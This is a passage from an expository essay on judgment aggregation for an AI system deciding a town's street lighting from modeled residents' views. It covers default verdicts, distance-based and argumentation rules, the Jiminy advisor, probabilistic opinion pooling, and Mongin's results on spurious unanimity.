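The obvious objection to leaving questions open is that some systems still have to act. A street lighting system that accepts p and q but has no verdict must still leave the lights on or off at midnight. A chatbot can answer a question by describing three positions, but the lighting system can't carry out all three. Wu and Bodhwani likewise grant that combining people's judgments can be useful when a system must choose an action.

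When the group reaches no verdict, the default therefore decides the outcome. If a verdict either way requires 67 residents to agree, the town doesn't reach one. The lights stay on if the default is on, as 65 residents want, and go off if the default is off, as 35 want. The residents' views are the same in both cases, and the system can truthfully report each time that the group reached no judgment. The effect is harsher in the ventilator case, because if the hospitals adopt no rule, the ventilators will still go to somebody, probably whoever arrives first.

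Whoever sets the default, the town has to defend it with reasons, like any other decision. With a threshold of 67, the town has already accepted that dark streets would stay safe, so it can't consistently keep the lights on because darkness is dangerous. That conflicts with the natural argument for lighting the streets, which is that an injury can't be undone, while a month of wasted electricity costs only money. The town could still argue that the vote on safety only just met the threshold and the models may be wrong, or that a change opposed by 65 residents should wait.

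This is a reason to leave the premises open rather than the verdict. With thresholds of 75 for the premises and 51 for the verdict, the lights stay on because 65 residents want them on, and the decision includes no claim about safety that could later turn out to be wrong. As with a vote on the verdict alone, residents then get no official reason that they could contest.

The system can also refer the question to real people. Zohny suggests moving ADEPT in this direction by having human moderators correct errors and clinicians or patient advocates debate alongside the personas. For the town, a useful referral would give the council the three tallies, the sizes of the three groups and an estimate of how often the models misrepresent their residents. Reporting only that the residents disagree would leave out most of the information the system has gathered.

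Unlike a tally of modeled judgments, a council can change the proposal, question residents directly and answer to them afterward. It still needs a procedure, because the councillors' own majorities can contradict one another. But residents can hold the councillors responsible for choosing that procedure.

Referral also takes people's time, so the system can't use it for every disputed decision. If a verdict required two-thirds agreement, many ordinary disagreements would go to the council, and busy councillors might start approving whatever the system suggests. It makes more sense to refer decisions that are hard to reverse, or whose outcome could change if a few models were wrong.

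Even then, the system needs a default until the answer arrives. If the council next meets in three months, the default will control the street lighting for about ninety nights.

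## Comparing whole sets of judgments and arguments

A system that must answer every question can also avoid contradicting itself by treating each consistent judgment set as a single option and choosing the one that best fits the residents' answers. It then doesn't need to rank premises above verdicts. But it gives up independence, and so loses the protection against strategic answers.

### The nearest consistent set

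The Hamming distance between two complete judgment sets is the number of questions they answer differently. For example, {p, q, r} and {p, not-q, not-r} differ on q and r, so their distance is 2. The best-known distance-based rule adds up the distances from each consistent set to all the individuals' sets and picks the set with the smallest total. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) formally defines this rule and calls it the Kemeny rule, after an older method of combining rankings.

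In the street-lights case, the four consistent sets compare as follows.

| The group accepts | Distance from each of the 35 | Distance from each of the 33 | Distance from each of the 32 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q and r | 0 | 2 | 2 | 130 |
| only p | 2 | 0 | 2 | 134 |
| only q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 136 |
| none of them | 3 | 1 | 1 | 170 |

The first set has the smallest total, so the lights go off.

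We can get the same totals from the tallies alone. The inconsistent majority set, {p, q, not-r}, has a total of 100, because every resident disagrees with it on exactly one question. Reversing one of its judgments adds the gap between the two sides of that vote, which is 36 for p (68 to 32), 34 for q and 30 for r. The rule picks the consistent set that adds the least to the total, which here means reversing the narrowest majority, the one against r.

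The premise-based procedure also gives this result, but the two methods differ when a large majority rejects the verdict. In the town where 49 residents accept only p, 49 accept only q and 2 accept both, reversing either premise adds 2 to the total and reversing the verdict adds 96. The distance-based rule therefore keeps the lights on, as 98 residents want. It also keeps them on in the case of the three blocs, where everyone rejects the verdict, but there three sets tie for the smallest total and each rejects a different condition, so the rule doesn't determine the reason for the decision.

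When the verdict requires all the premises, the rule never overturns a unanimous verdict, because somebody rejects each premise it might have to reverse, so reversing that premise adds less disagreement. Unanimous verdicts can be overturned when the premises determine the verdict in other ways. Suppose the lights should go off if at least two of twenty conditions hold, and each of ten groups of ten residents accepts a separate pair. Everyone wants the lights off, but each condition has 90 votes against it. Turning the lights off would require reversing the majority on two conditions, which adds 80 disagreements each, while rejecting the verdict adds only 100, so the rule keeps the lights on.

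Small changes in the premise votes can also decide the outcome. Suppose three of the 32 residents who accept only q accepted only p instead. The vote on r would still be 35 to 65, and both premises would still pass, with 71 votes for p and 64 for q. But the majority for q would now be the narrowest, so the rule would reject q and keep the lights on. Modeling three residents wrongly in this way would have the same effect.

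### Other measures of disagreement

The philosopher Gabriella Pigozzi brought this approach to judgment aggregation in 2006 from belief merging, a branch of computer science that combines conflicting databases, sensor readings or expert reports into one consistent body of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that merging requires the result to satisfy given constraints, and that the linking rule can serve as one in judgment aggregation. The designer chooses how to measure the distance between two sets and how to combine the distances into one score.

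Instead of the Hamming distance, the designer could use the "drastic" distance, which is 0 if two sets are identical and 1 otherwise. Minimizing the total distance then selects the judgment set that the most people hold. In the town, that is {p, q, r}, with 35 holders, so the lights go off again. But partial agreement doesn't count under this measure. If the system also asked whether the library should open on Sundays, and the 35 split 18 to 17 while all of the 33 said yes, the 33 would be the largest group and the lights would stay on.

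A rule can also keep the Hamming distance but consider how evenly it is spread across people. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) argues for rules that consider whether satisfaction is equally distributed, challenging the traditional view that the majority's will is the ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with three friends choosing a birthday present. Two want to give a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. Minimizing the total disagreement selects both presents. An egalitarian rule selects just one, so that each friend is disappointed on one point.

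*An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) shows the same contrast in a worked example with three agents. An outcome with the smallest total distance, 3, fits two agents perfectly and contradicts the third on every point. An egalitarian rule prefers an outcome at distances of 2, 1 and 0, because its worst-off agent is at distance 2 instead of 3.

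Protecting the worst-off person is risky when that person is modeled, because the model may be wrong. Suppose 99 modeled residents accept p, q and r, and one accepts none of them. If the group accepts all three, it differs from the one resident on three questions. If it accepts only p, or only q, it differs from each resident on at most two. A rule that minimizes the largest distance therefore accepts only p or only q, which leaves the lights on against the judgment of 99 modeled residents.

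Belief merging also lets people leave questions open. The rule then measures the distance to the nearest complete set that fits what the person does believe, so the system doesn't have to require a yes or no from a model that has no basis for one. But if the 33 who accept only p had no view on safety, and therefore none on the verdict, their distance from {p, q, r} would be zero, as if they had supported it. A resident who doesn't know whether dark streets are safe might not want to be counted as a supporter.

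### Counting the verdict twice

Suppose a river divides the town, and the system asks separately whether the lights should go off on the north side and on the south side. Everyone thinks the two sides should be treated alike, so each resident gives her earlier answer on r for both sides. The totals change as follows.

| The group accepts | Verdict asked once | Verdict asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| both premises and the verdict | 130 | 195 |
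| only p | 134 | 169 |
| only q | 136 | 171 |
| none of them | 170 | 205 |

The lights now stay on, although no resident has changed her mind about anything. The official reason is now that the streets would not be safe, which 67 of the 100 residents deny. The result depends on how the designer divided the question into propositions.

The outcome changes well before the weight on the verdict is doubled. If each disagreement about the verdict counts w times as much as a disagreement about a premise, reversing the verdict adds 30w to the total disagreement and reversing q adds 34. The lights therefore stay on once w exceeds about 1.13. A weight of zero gives the premise-based procedure. Treating all propositions equally is one point on this scale, not a neutral choice between premises and verdict, and in this town it is close to the weight at which the outcome changes.

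When a rule merges beliefs using the Hamming distance, the result can depend on which propositions somebody chose as basic, because the distance counts those propositions. Most belief-merging rules satisfy a principle called the irrelevance of syntax, under which it makes no difference whether someone states "a" and "b" separately or states "a and b". But this principle covers only how people word their beliefs, not the choice of basic propositions.

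A designer could delete exact duplicate questions, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. For example, a system might also ask whether to put up warning signs, or whether to hand out torches, and nearly everyone's answers might follow their verdict on the lights. If a language model drafts the questions, a topic could gain weight just because the model wrote more questions about it.

The ranked-agenda rule avoids the problem of duplicates. It goes through the majority judgments from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. In the town, it accepts p, then q, and then has to accept r, however many times the system includes r. But splitting a premise can still change the result. In the earlier example, 55 of 100 residents doubted that the streets would be safe, some because of crime and others because of accidents. If the system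 includes only one question about safety, the rule rejects the claim that the streets would be safe. If the system also includes separate questions about crime and accidents, the rule accepts the larger majorities' judgments on those first and then has to accept that the streets would be safe.

### Large agendas

With two premises, the system has four consistent sets to compare. With 30 independent premises it has more than a billion, and with 50 more than 10¹⁵. Adding propositions can therefore make the comparison much more work, but adding residents hardly affects it because the Kemeny rule uses only the tallies.

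*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that computing the result is much harder for the distance-based rule than for simpler rules. Majority voting, any uniform threshold and the premise-based procedure take polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the distance-based rule, the problem is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ.

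The question "Is there a consistent judgment set with a total distance of at most 130?" may be hard to answer, but if someone supplies such a set, we can check it quickly. Questions like this make up the class NP. Problems in Θ₂ᵖ are those we could solve quickly if we had instant answers to a small number of NP questions. In the town, the smallest total lies between 0 and 300, so we could find it with nine such questions by halving the range each time. With one more, we could find out whether a set with that total includes r. "Complete" means that every problem in Θ₂ᵖ can be translated into this one, so a fast general method for the distance-based rule would give us a fast method for all of them.

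Choosing a different rule doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, de Haan and colleagues (2020) studied eleven rules that work on any agenda, always give consistent results and have attracted significant attention. All eleven, including the ranked-agenda rule and the rule that minimizes the largest distance, are harder than NP.

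These results describe the worst case. An agenda like the town's stays easy even with a thousand premises, because the system only has to find the narrowest majority. The hard cases are agendas on which many verdicts share premises and constrain one another. Good software helps even with these. *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2023) and *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (2024) use solvers, which are programs that search for combinations of yes and no that satisfy logical constraints. Their exact methods handled much larger problems than earlier ones could.

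A system that runs out of time might settle for a judgment set that is nearly the best, but that set can lead to a different decision. In the street-lights case, stopping at a set with a total of 134, only 3% above the minimum, would leave the lights on instead of turning them off.

### Arguments and attacks

A distance reflects that a resident answered no to both q and r, but not that she rejects r because of q. Formal argumentation represents this connection. An argument here is a conclusion together with the reasons for it, and one argument can attack another by contradicting its conclusion, contradicting something it assumes, or denying that its reasons support its conclusion. A vote on p, q and r can't express the last kind of attack. For example, a resident might accept that accidents didn't rise in another town but deny that this shows anything, because that town had a curfew.

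An extension is a set of arguments that we can accept together. No member attacks another, and whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument back. A preferred extension is one that we cannot enlarge without breaking these conditions. If there are several preferred extensions, the arguments alone don't determine which one to accept.

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed using this method to combine the moral views of an AI system's stakeholders. Each stakeholder has an "avatar" in the system, and together the avatars form a moral council that acts as the system's conscience, as the cricket does for Pinocchio. The researchers say they don't want to decide moral questions by majority.

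Their example is a smart home whose air sensors detect marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law supply norms, from which the system builds four arguments, and its own observations supply a fifth:

- A (parents): Smoking marijuana is bad behavior, and parents should be told of bad behavior. Once they know, the home should not alert the police.
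- B (law): A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the home should alert the police.
- C (manufacturer): The company should do good to its customers, so the home should not report them unless the law requires it.
- D (teenager): If the marijuana is medical, smoking it doesn't show that anyone broke the law.
- E (observation): The smoking is recreational.

A and C both conflict with B. D attacks the step in B from smoking to lawbreaking, but E defeats D, and nothing attacks E. This leaves two preferred extensions: {B, E}, which supports calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which doesn't.

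### How a ranking of values decides

The 2019 system chooses between them using the values behind the arguments. B is based on legality and health. A and C together are based on responsibility, autonomy, health, privacy and the good of customers. Liao and colleagues assume this ranking, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of customers and health.

They consider two ways of comparing sets of values. Under what they call the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. The extension with B wins because legality outranks every value in the other extension, so the home calls the police. Under the elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains a value that ranks no higher than any value in the first. Both extensions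 contain health, the lowest value, so they tie.

With a strict ranking like this one, the democratic principle amounts to comparing each side's highest value, and the elitist principle to comparing each side's lowest. If we swap the top two values, legality and responsibility, the home alerts only the parents under the democratic principle. The order of the other four values makes no difference. The democratic principle also ignores how many stakeholders are on each side. Under the original ranking, the home calls the police even though two of the three stakeholders object. Liao and colleagues leave the number and importance of stakeholders to later work. Their system takes the ranking as given, and they call deciding on it an open challenge.

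### The Jiminy advisor

The final design, from *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), drops the ranking of values. It represents each stakeholder by three kinds of norms. Some state what ought to happen, some state what counts as what (for instance, that a signature counts as a contract), and some permit exceptions. The advisor searches four levels for a recommendation without conflicting obligations and can stop at the first level where it finds one.

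The running example is now a smart speaker that has recorded signs of a serious danger to society. The law requires devices to comply with it, and companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The user's norms are to protect users' privacy and report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a danger, and also states that a company registered in Norway does business there. The example stipulates which of these aims conflict.

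| Level | What the advisor considers | Recommendations in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's arguments separately | obey the law / protect privacy / collect data |
| 2 | All the arguments together | collect data and report the danger / protect privacy |
| 3 | All the norms together, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders | obey the law, follow the GDPR and report / collect data and report / follow the GDPR and protect privacy |
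| 4 | Rules about which stakeholder takes priority | none: obey the law, follow the GDPR and report |

The third level makes the dispute worse here, because the manufacturer's statement that it does business in Norway combines with the law's norm for such companies to produce a new argument for following the GDPR, which neither stakeholder had made alone. In a variant where the law instead permits the company not to protect privacy, the third level settles the dispute. Everaere and colleagues describe the same effect in belief merging. If one agent believes "if b then c" and another believes b, the group may conclude c even though no agent had concluded it alone.

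At the fourth level, the law takes priority over the manufacturer because the device collects data, and over the user because the device has found a danger. If there had been no danger, the user would have taken priority over the law. The designer sets these rules, and a stakeholder cannot use its own contested claims to trigger a rule in its favor. If a conflict still remains, the advisor can leave the choice to the system it advises, or pass on the obligations from some set of extensions that don't conflict.

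Although the stakeholders must foresee the sensitive situations in advance, Liao and colleagues give a reason not to settle each one before the system goes on sale. Stakeholders can change over the system's lifetime, and the advisor can add or remove them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), on agents that learn to follow norms, calls this separation of stakeholders the design's most interesting feature. Speed is another limit, since the number of possible extensions can grow exponentially from one level to the next. For urgent decisions, the advisor can give the best recommendation it has found by a deadline.

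The method suits a few institutions better than a hundred residents. In the street-lights case, the claims for and against the benefit attack each other, and so do the claims for and against safety. That gives four preferred extensions, one for each consistent judgment set, including the one that nobody holds. The method counts an argument once however many people make it, so the result doesn't reflect that 68 residents see a benefit and 32 don't.

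A designer could add a rule that the claim with more supporters wins, which amounts to the premise-based procedure. The claims that there is a benefit and that the streets are safe would then defeat their opposites. Each of the 65 residents who want the lights on relies on one of the defeated claims, so their arguments would be defeated too, and the lights would go off.

### What to tell the person who lost

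Suppose the distance-based rule turns off the lights, and one of the 33 residents who fear for safety asks why. The system can tell her that the decision contradicts 130 of the residents' 300 answers, and that every other consistent set of answers contradicts at least 134. These counts are accurate, and she can check them. They don't address accidents, though the system can add that 67 residents expect safe streets, and she can dispute that expectation with evidence. She could also ask why the verdict counts only as much as each premise. The system has no good answer, since a slightly higher weight on the verdict would have kept the lights on.

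The explanation is weaker when the rule overturns a premise. In the version with the river, the lights stay on because the group declares the streets unsafe. A resident who thinks they are safe would learn that 66 others share her view, and that the group rejected it because rejecting the benefit instead would have overruled one more person.

The Jiminy advisor can give a more specific answer. Liao and colleagues want explanations to be contrastive, meaning they give the reason the system chose one action instead of another. The user whose privacy the speaker failed to protect can learn that the law's argument defeated hers because the speaker had detected a danger. She then knows which fact to challenge, since without the danger her norms would have prevailed over the law's.

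But some of these explanations are circular, which makes them less informative than they look. In the smart home, the system would tell the parents that it rejected their argument because it accepted the law's, and that it accepted the law's because it rejected theirs and the other objections. The two arguments attack each other, so the same reasoning could equally justify accepting the parents' argument and rejecting the law's. The law's argument prevails because legality ranks above responsibility, and the system can only report that somebody ranked them that way.

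Choosing by distance and explaining by argument can leave people unaware of what decided the outcome. A designer might combine the two because tallies handle a large town better and arguments give people more to respond to. The resident who fears for safety would then hear that the case for safe streets had defeated hers, but not that the lights would have stayed on if three other residents had answered differently about the premises.

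## Using probabilities instead of yes and no

In the votes and distance calculations so far, a resident who is barely convinced that dark streets would stay safe counts as much as one who has no doubt. The lighting system could account for this difference by asking each modeled resident how sure she is of each proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1.

### Averaging the probabilities

Linear pooling combines probabilities by taking a weighted average. If Pᵢ(A) is person i's probability for proposition A, the group's probability is

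P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, the group is 50% sure. If the third gets half as much weight as each of the others, because her work isn't directly on polio, the figure falls to 46%.

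The result is always coherent, meaning it obeys the laws of probability. For example, a coherent person's probability for p equals her probability for "p and q" plus her probability for "p but not q". If this equation holds for every resident, it also holds for the averages.

We can treat the answers in the street-lights case as probabilities of 1 for yes and 0 for no. With equal weights, the averages are 0.68 for p, 0.67 for q and 0.35 for r. These figures are consistent, since they correspond to a 35% chance that both premises hold, a 33% chance that only p does and a 32% chance that only q does. The contradiction returns only if the system rounds each figure to a yes or a no.

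With yes-or-no judgments, often only dictatorships satisfy both independence and unanimity preservation. With probabilities, every weighted average satisfies the corresponding conditions, and as List notes, equal weights also give anonymity. McConway proved in 1981 that weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy these two conditions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, state the theorem for agendas that have at least three basic possibilities and include every proposition built from them with "and", "or" and "not". The theorem helps explain why yes-or-no judgments are so much harder to combine. If yes is 1 and no is 0, a weighted average of the judgments is sure to be 0 or 1 only if one person has all the weight.

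Under the distance-based rule, asking about the verdict twice could change the decision. Averaging also removes this problem, because the average for each proposition depends only on the answers about that proposition.

A system that averages probabilities must keep each person's weight the same for every proposition. Suppose it gives an engineer all the weight on safety (q) and a resident all the weight on benefit (p). If the engineer is certain that only q holds and the resident is certain that only p does, the average gives both premises probability 1, even though both people give r probability 0. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since a user whose agent is 70% sure can raise the average by making the agent report 100%.

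### Multiplying the premises

The system could instead start from the premises, as the premise-based procedure does. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List (2014) propose pooling the probabilities of basic events first and letting these constrain the rest. In the town, the premises average 0.68 and 0.67, so the probability of r could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.67. To get a single number, the system must assume how the premises are related. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies their averages and gets about 0.456, well above the 0.35 it gets by averaging the answers on r.

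The two figures differ because linear pooling does not preserve probabilistic independence. Two propositions are independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged, in which case the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. This holds for each resident, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, but not for the averages. The averaged probability of q drops from 0.67 to 0.35/0.68, or about 0.51, once p is given. Because the residents who doubt one premise all accept the other, averaging creates a connection between the benefit and safety that no resident believes in.

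For two people who each treat the premises as independent, the gap is

P(p and q) − P(p)P(q) = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂),

where w is the first person's weight and p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂ are their probabilities for the premises. The gap is zero only if one person has all the weight, or the two agree about p, or they agree about q. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to work by Laddaga and by Lehrer and Wagner. Suppose one resident gives p 0.9 and q 0.5, and another gives p 0.5 and q 0.9. Each gives r 0.45, but multiplying their average premises gives 0.49. The procedure has overruled a unanimous probability, much as the premise-based procedure could overturn a unanimous verdict. In the case of the three blocs, it would give a probability of about 0.30 to a verdict that everyone considers certainly wrong.

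Suppose that, compared with leaving the lights on, switching them off gains the town 3 units if both premises hold and loses it 2 units otherwise. At a probability of 0.35, the expected result is 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 2, a loss of 0.25, so the town should leave the lights on. At 0.456, the expected result is a gain of about 0.28, so the town should switch them off.

The town also loses money if it mixes the two figures. Suppose it sells a bet for 0.35 that pays 1 if both premises hold. If it agrees with its residents that the premises are independent, it will also pay 0.456 for a bet that returns 0.67 if p is true, and then stake that 0.67 on q to win 1. The second arrangement pays the town 1 exactly when it owes 1 on the first, so the town loses 0.106 whatever happens. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a general argument of this kind, by Kyburg and Pittarelli, as a reason to preserve independence. The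 town could also avoid the loss by using the averages throughout, but then it would have to price q at 0.51 once it knew that p was true, which no resident would think reasonable.

Dietrich and List reply that people may judge two things independent by coincidence, and that a group need only preserve independence that reflects how the causes work. The money saved depends mainly on electricity prices and accidents depend mainly on traffic, so the town has a good reason to prefer 0.456 if the averages really are probabilities that the premises are true.

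### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For each possible combination of answers to the premises, the system raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so they add up to 1. For the three epidemiologists, this gives 49% instead of 50%.

The method cannot handle certainty. In the street-lights case, each of the four combinations gets a probability of 0 from at least one resident, so every product is 0 and the products cannot be rescaled. Suppose instead that every resident is 98% sure of each of her answers about the premises and treats the premises as independent.

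| Method | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Geometric pooling favors the combination that nobody considers almost impossible. A resident who accepts only p assigns about a 2% chance to both premises holding, but only a 0.04% chance to q alone holding. In this example the premises also remain independent after pooling, since their probabilities, 0.80 and 0.79, multiply to 0.63, the probability that both hold. Dietrich and List note that geometric pooling doesn't preserve independence in general.

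The result depends heavily on tiny probabilities. If each resident instead gave 97% to her own combination and 1% to each of the other three, geometric pooling would put r at only 0.33. Choosing between the two figures would require knowing whether a resident gives an outcome a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 2,500 chance, and few people could tell the system which they meant.

Splitting one possibility into several can also change the result. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who each think there is a 50% chance of no rain, but who disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the system pools their probabilities for rain and no rain, the chance of no rain stays at 50%. If it pools their probabilities for heavy rain, light rain and no rain, that chance rises to about 51%.

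The main argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether the system pools people's views before or after updating on new evidence. With averaging, the order matters. Suppose new accident records from another town show no increase. One resident had thought this result 80% likely, and it makes her 90% sure that the streets would stay safe. Another had thought it 20% likely, and it makes him only 30% sure. If the system averages their updated views with equal weights, it gets 60%. If it averages their original views and then updates, it gets 78%. Somebody who controls when the records come out could therefore influence the decision.

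Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is a serious fault in linear pooling. The first resident predicted the records better, so she arguably deserves more weight afterward. Raising her weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would make the two answers match.

Neither method suits people who have separate evidence. Dietrich and List argue that if several experts use different data and each move from a low starting probability to 90%, the group should be more than 90% sure. They recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. This would be risky for 100 modeled residents that run on one language model, because their agreement may come from a shared error.

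### The share who agree and the chance of being right

The 0.68 for p is the share of residents who accept p, which is also the chance that a resident picked at random accepts it. It is not the chance that p is true, and for a factual premise the two can differ greatly. Suppose q had a 50% chance of being true before anyone was asked, and each of 100 residents independently had a 70% chance of being right about it. If 67 accepted q and 33 rejected it, q would almost certainly be true. If they had all relied on the same newspaper article, the same split would be much weaker evidence for q.

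A moral premise may not have a probability of being true, though a person who thinks the question has a right answer can be 68% sure of the premise. In a town of 100 where 68 residents are certain that a benefit is worthwhile and 32 are certain that it isn't, the average confidence is 0.68, the same as in a town where everyone is 68% sure. Residents of the first town disagree and may need a compromise, while those of the second share a doubt and may need more thought or information. Multiplying the share of residents who accept one premise by the probability that another is true gives a number that is neither the share who accept both nor the chance that both are true.

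### Pooling moral scores from several models

This ambiguity affects *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which pooled language models' moral judgments on 42,501 dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shortened each story. Several language models, including GPT-4o mini, then scored the narrator's behavior from 0 to 1 on justice, virtue, duty, overall benefit and common sense.

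The pooling method assumes that each behavior is either acceptable or unacceptable under each heading, and that the scores are noisy evidence of which it is. It calculates the probability that each case is acceptable from estimates of how each model scores acceptable and unacceptable behavior. It then uses those probabilities to revise the estimates, and repeats both steps. Models that separate the two kinds of case clearly and consistently get more influence.

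The researchers tested the method by adding a fake model that gave random scores of 0 or 1 to a group of four real ones. Under plain averaging, the fake model's scores matched the group's result more closely than any real model's, because its scores were always extreme while the real models' scores were usually moderate. Under the new method, the fake model had almost no effect.

The method also identified Llama 2 13B as an outlier on duty and overall benefit. Yuan and colleagues adjusted how that model represents the names of the two corresponding moral theories. On a 100-point scale, its agreement with the group rose from 38 to 59 on duty and from 42 to 50 on overall benefit. The gains shrank to about 6 points each when a fifth model was added to the group. In a group of four Llama models, the same adjustment to the weakest member reduced agreement.

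The pooled judgment agreed only modestly with human raters, matching them on 56% of 400 cases for duty and 61% for overall benefit. On the cases that raters found clearest, it matched 68% and 78% of the time. The models tested are old, but the design has a problem that newer ones would not fix. The prompt asked how likely the public was to see the behavior as moral. A model could reasonably answer with the share of people who would approve, but the method treats this answer as evidence about a hidden yes-or-no answer. If 60% of people would approve of something and all four models correctly report 0.6, the pooled result is about 0.99 using the study's own estimates of the models. The calculation also assumes that the models err independently, which Kohli's results contradict.

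Yuan and colleagues say they want a coherent reference point rather than moral truth. For that purpose, designers should decide in advance whether a system is estimating how many people approve of an act or whether the act is right. If it is estimating the share who approve, it shouldn't turn a consistent report of 60% into near certainty.

### When beliefs and values both differ

A system could avoid assigning a probability to p by asking residents how much they value each outcome and using probabilities only for questions of fact. It would then choose the act with the highest expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. But combining beliefs and values creates a new conflict.

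Suppose that if the lights go off, either the streets will be deserted at night or the dark sky will draw crowds of stargazers. Ada expects deserted streets and would like them, while Ben expects crowds and would like them. The values below are gains or losses compared with leaving the lights on.

| | Chance of deserted streets | Value if deserted | Value if crowded | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
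| Ada | 0.8 | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | −6 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** |

Ada and Ben both want the lights off, but by the averages, leaving them on is better. They agree only because their disagreement about what will happen cancels out their disagreement about whether it would be good. This is Mongin's main example of spurious unanimity, and the supporters of his bridge agreed in the same way.

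Spurious agreement is common. Mongin shows that, in standard expected utility theory, two people agree spuriously on infinitely many choices if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

Mongin proved in 1995 that no method of averaging can avoid the conflict. Suppose that each person maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group follows the Pareto principle, preferring one act to another whenever everyone does. If people differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group must take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single person. Under the same conditions, no rule satisfies a stronger form of the principle that also covers cases where some people are indifferent. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, contrast this with an earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows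 that when everyone accepts the same probabilities, the group can satisfy the Pareto principle by adding up people's utilities with suitable weights.

### Which agreements should bind the group

The usual response is to weaken the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) applies it only to choices that involve beliefs everyone shares. The group's probabilities and utilities are then both weighted combinations of the individual ones, as in the bottom row of the table. The group may therefore keep the lights on against Ada and Ben's wishes.

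*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) offers a less restrictive test. A unanimous preference counts only if there is one belief under which everyone would still have it. In one example, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet a dollar each, and both expect to gain. The bet fails the test because they couldn't both expect to gain if they shared the same belief. In another example, an inventor who is 90% sure of success offers an investor half the profit in return for funding. The investor puts the chance at 30%, but the deal passes the test because both would still want it if they agreed on 90%.

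Ada and Ben fail this test. Ada wants the lights off only if the chance of deserted streets is above 60%, and Ben wants them off only if it is below 40%. One of them must be misjudging the odds, and whatever happens, one of them will regret the decision.

Mongin would go further and discount some agreements that involve no uncertainty. In a variant of his bridge example, everybody knows that the bridge will end a traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants to end the traditional way of life and dislikes the added convenience for the poor, while the other group feels the reverse. Each cares more about the effect it wants, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks an observer need not endorse this bridge either. Gilboa and colleagues accept unanimous preferences under certainty because they think beliefs can be mistaken but tastes cannot. Their view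 seems more convincing here because both groups, unlike Ada and Ben, will still be glad of the bridge after it opens.

Another proposal applies the Pareto principle only to outcomes, not to uncertain prospects. This determines how the group should combine utilities but, as Mongin objects, not which probabilities it should use. Letting people hold a range of probabilities instead of one doesn't help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, a 2025 paper, proves an impossibility result for a variant of the Pareto principle even when everyone has the same range.

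Even a shared belief can be a poor guide if people have different evidence for it. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. If 10% of the balls are white, a person who drew white will say 10%, since the other ball was probably black. If both say 10%, any weighted average is also 10%. But the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number was certainly even.

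*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the 2004 proposal can commit a group to a choice everyone would reject after sharing what they know. In Mongin's example, the two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. This is a reason for the lighting system to ask each modeled resident what she has seen as well as how sure she is. Two residents who each give dark streets a 60% chance of staying safe may have noticed different hazards, and both might be much less sure if each learned what the other had noticed.

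## Who chooses the premises, the order and the rule

Every method that gives the lighting system a usable answer also leaves someone a choice that can determine that answer. The same judgments from residents can lead to the lights going off or staying on, depending on how the system divides up the questions, what order they come in, or which rule combines the answers.

### The order of the questions

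Under a sequential priority rule, as List defines it, the group settles the propositions one at a time. It adopts the majority judgment on each proposition unless that judgment contradicts what it has already accepted, in which case it accepts what follows from its earlier judgments. The premise-based procedure is the special case in which the group settles the premises first.

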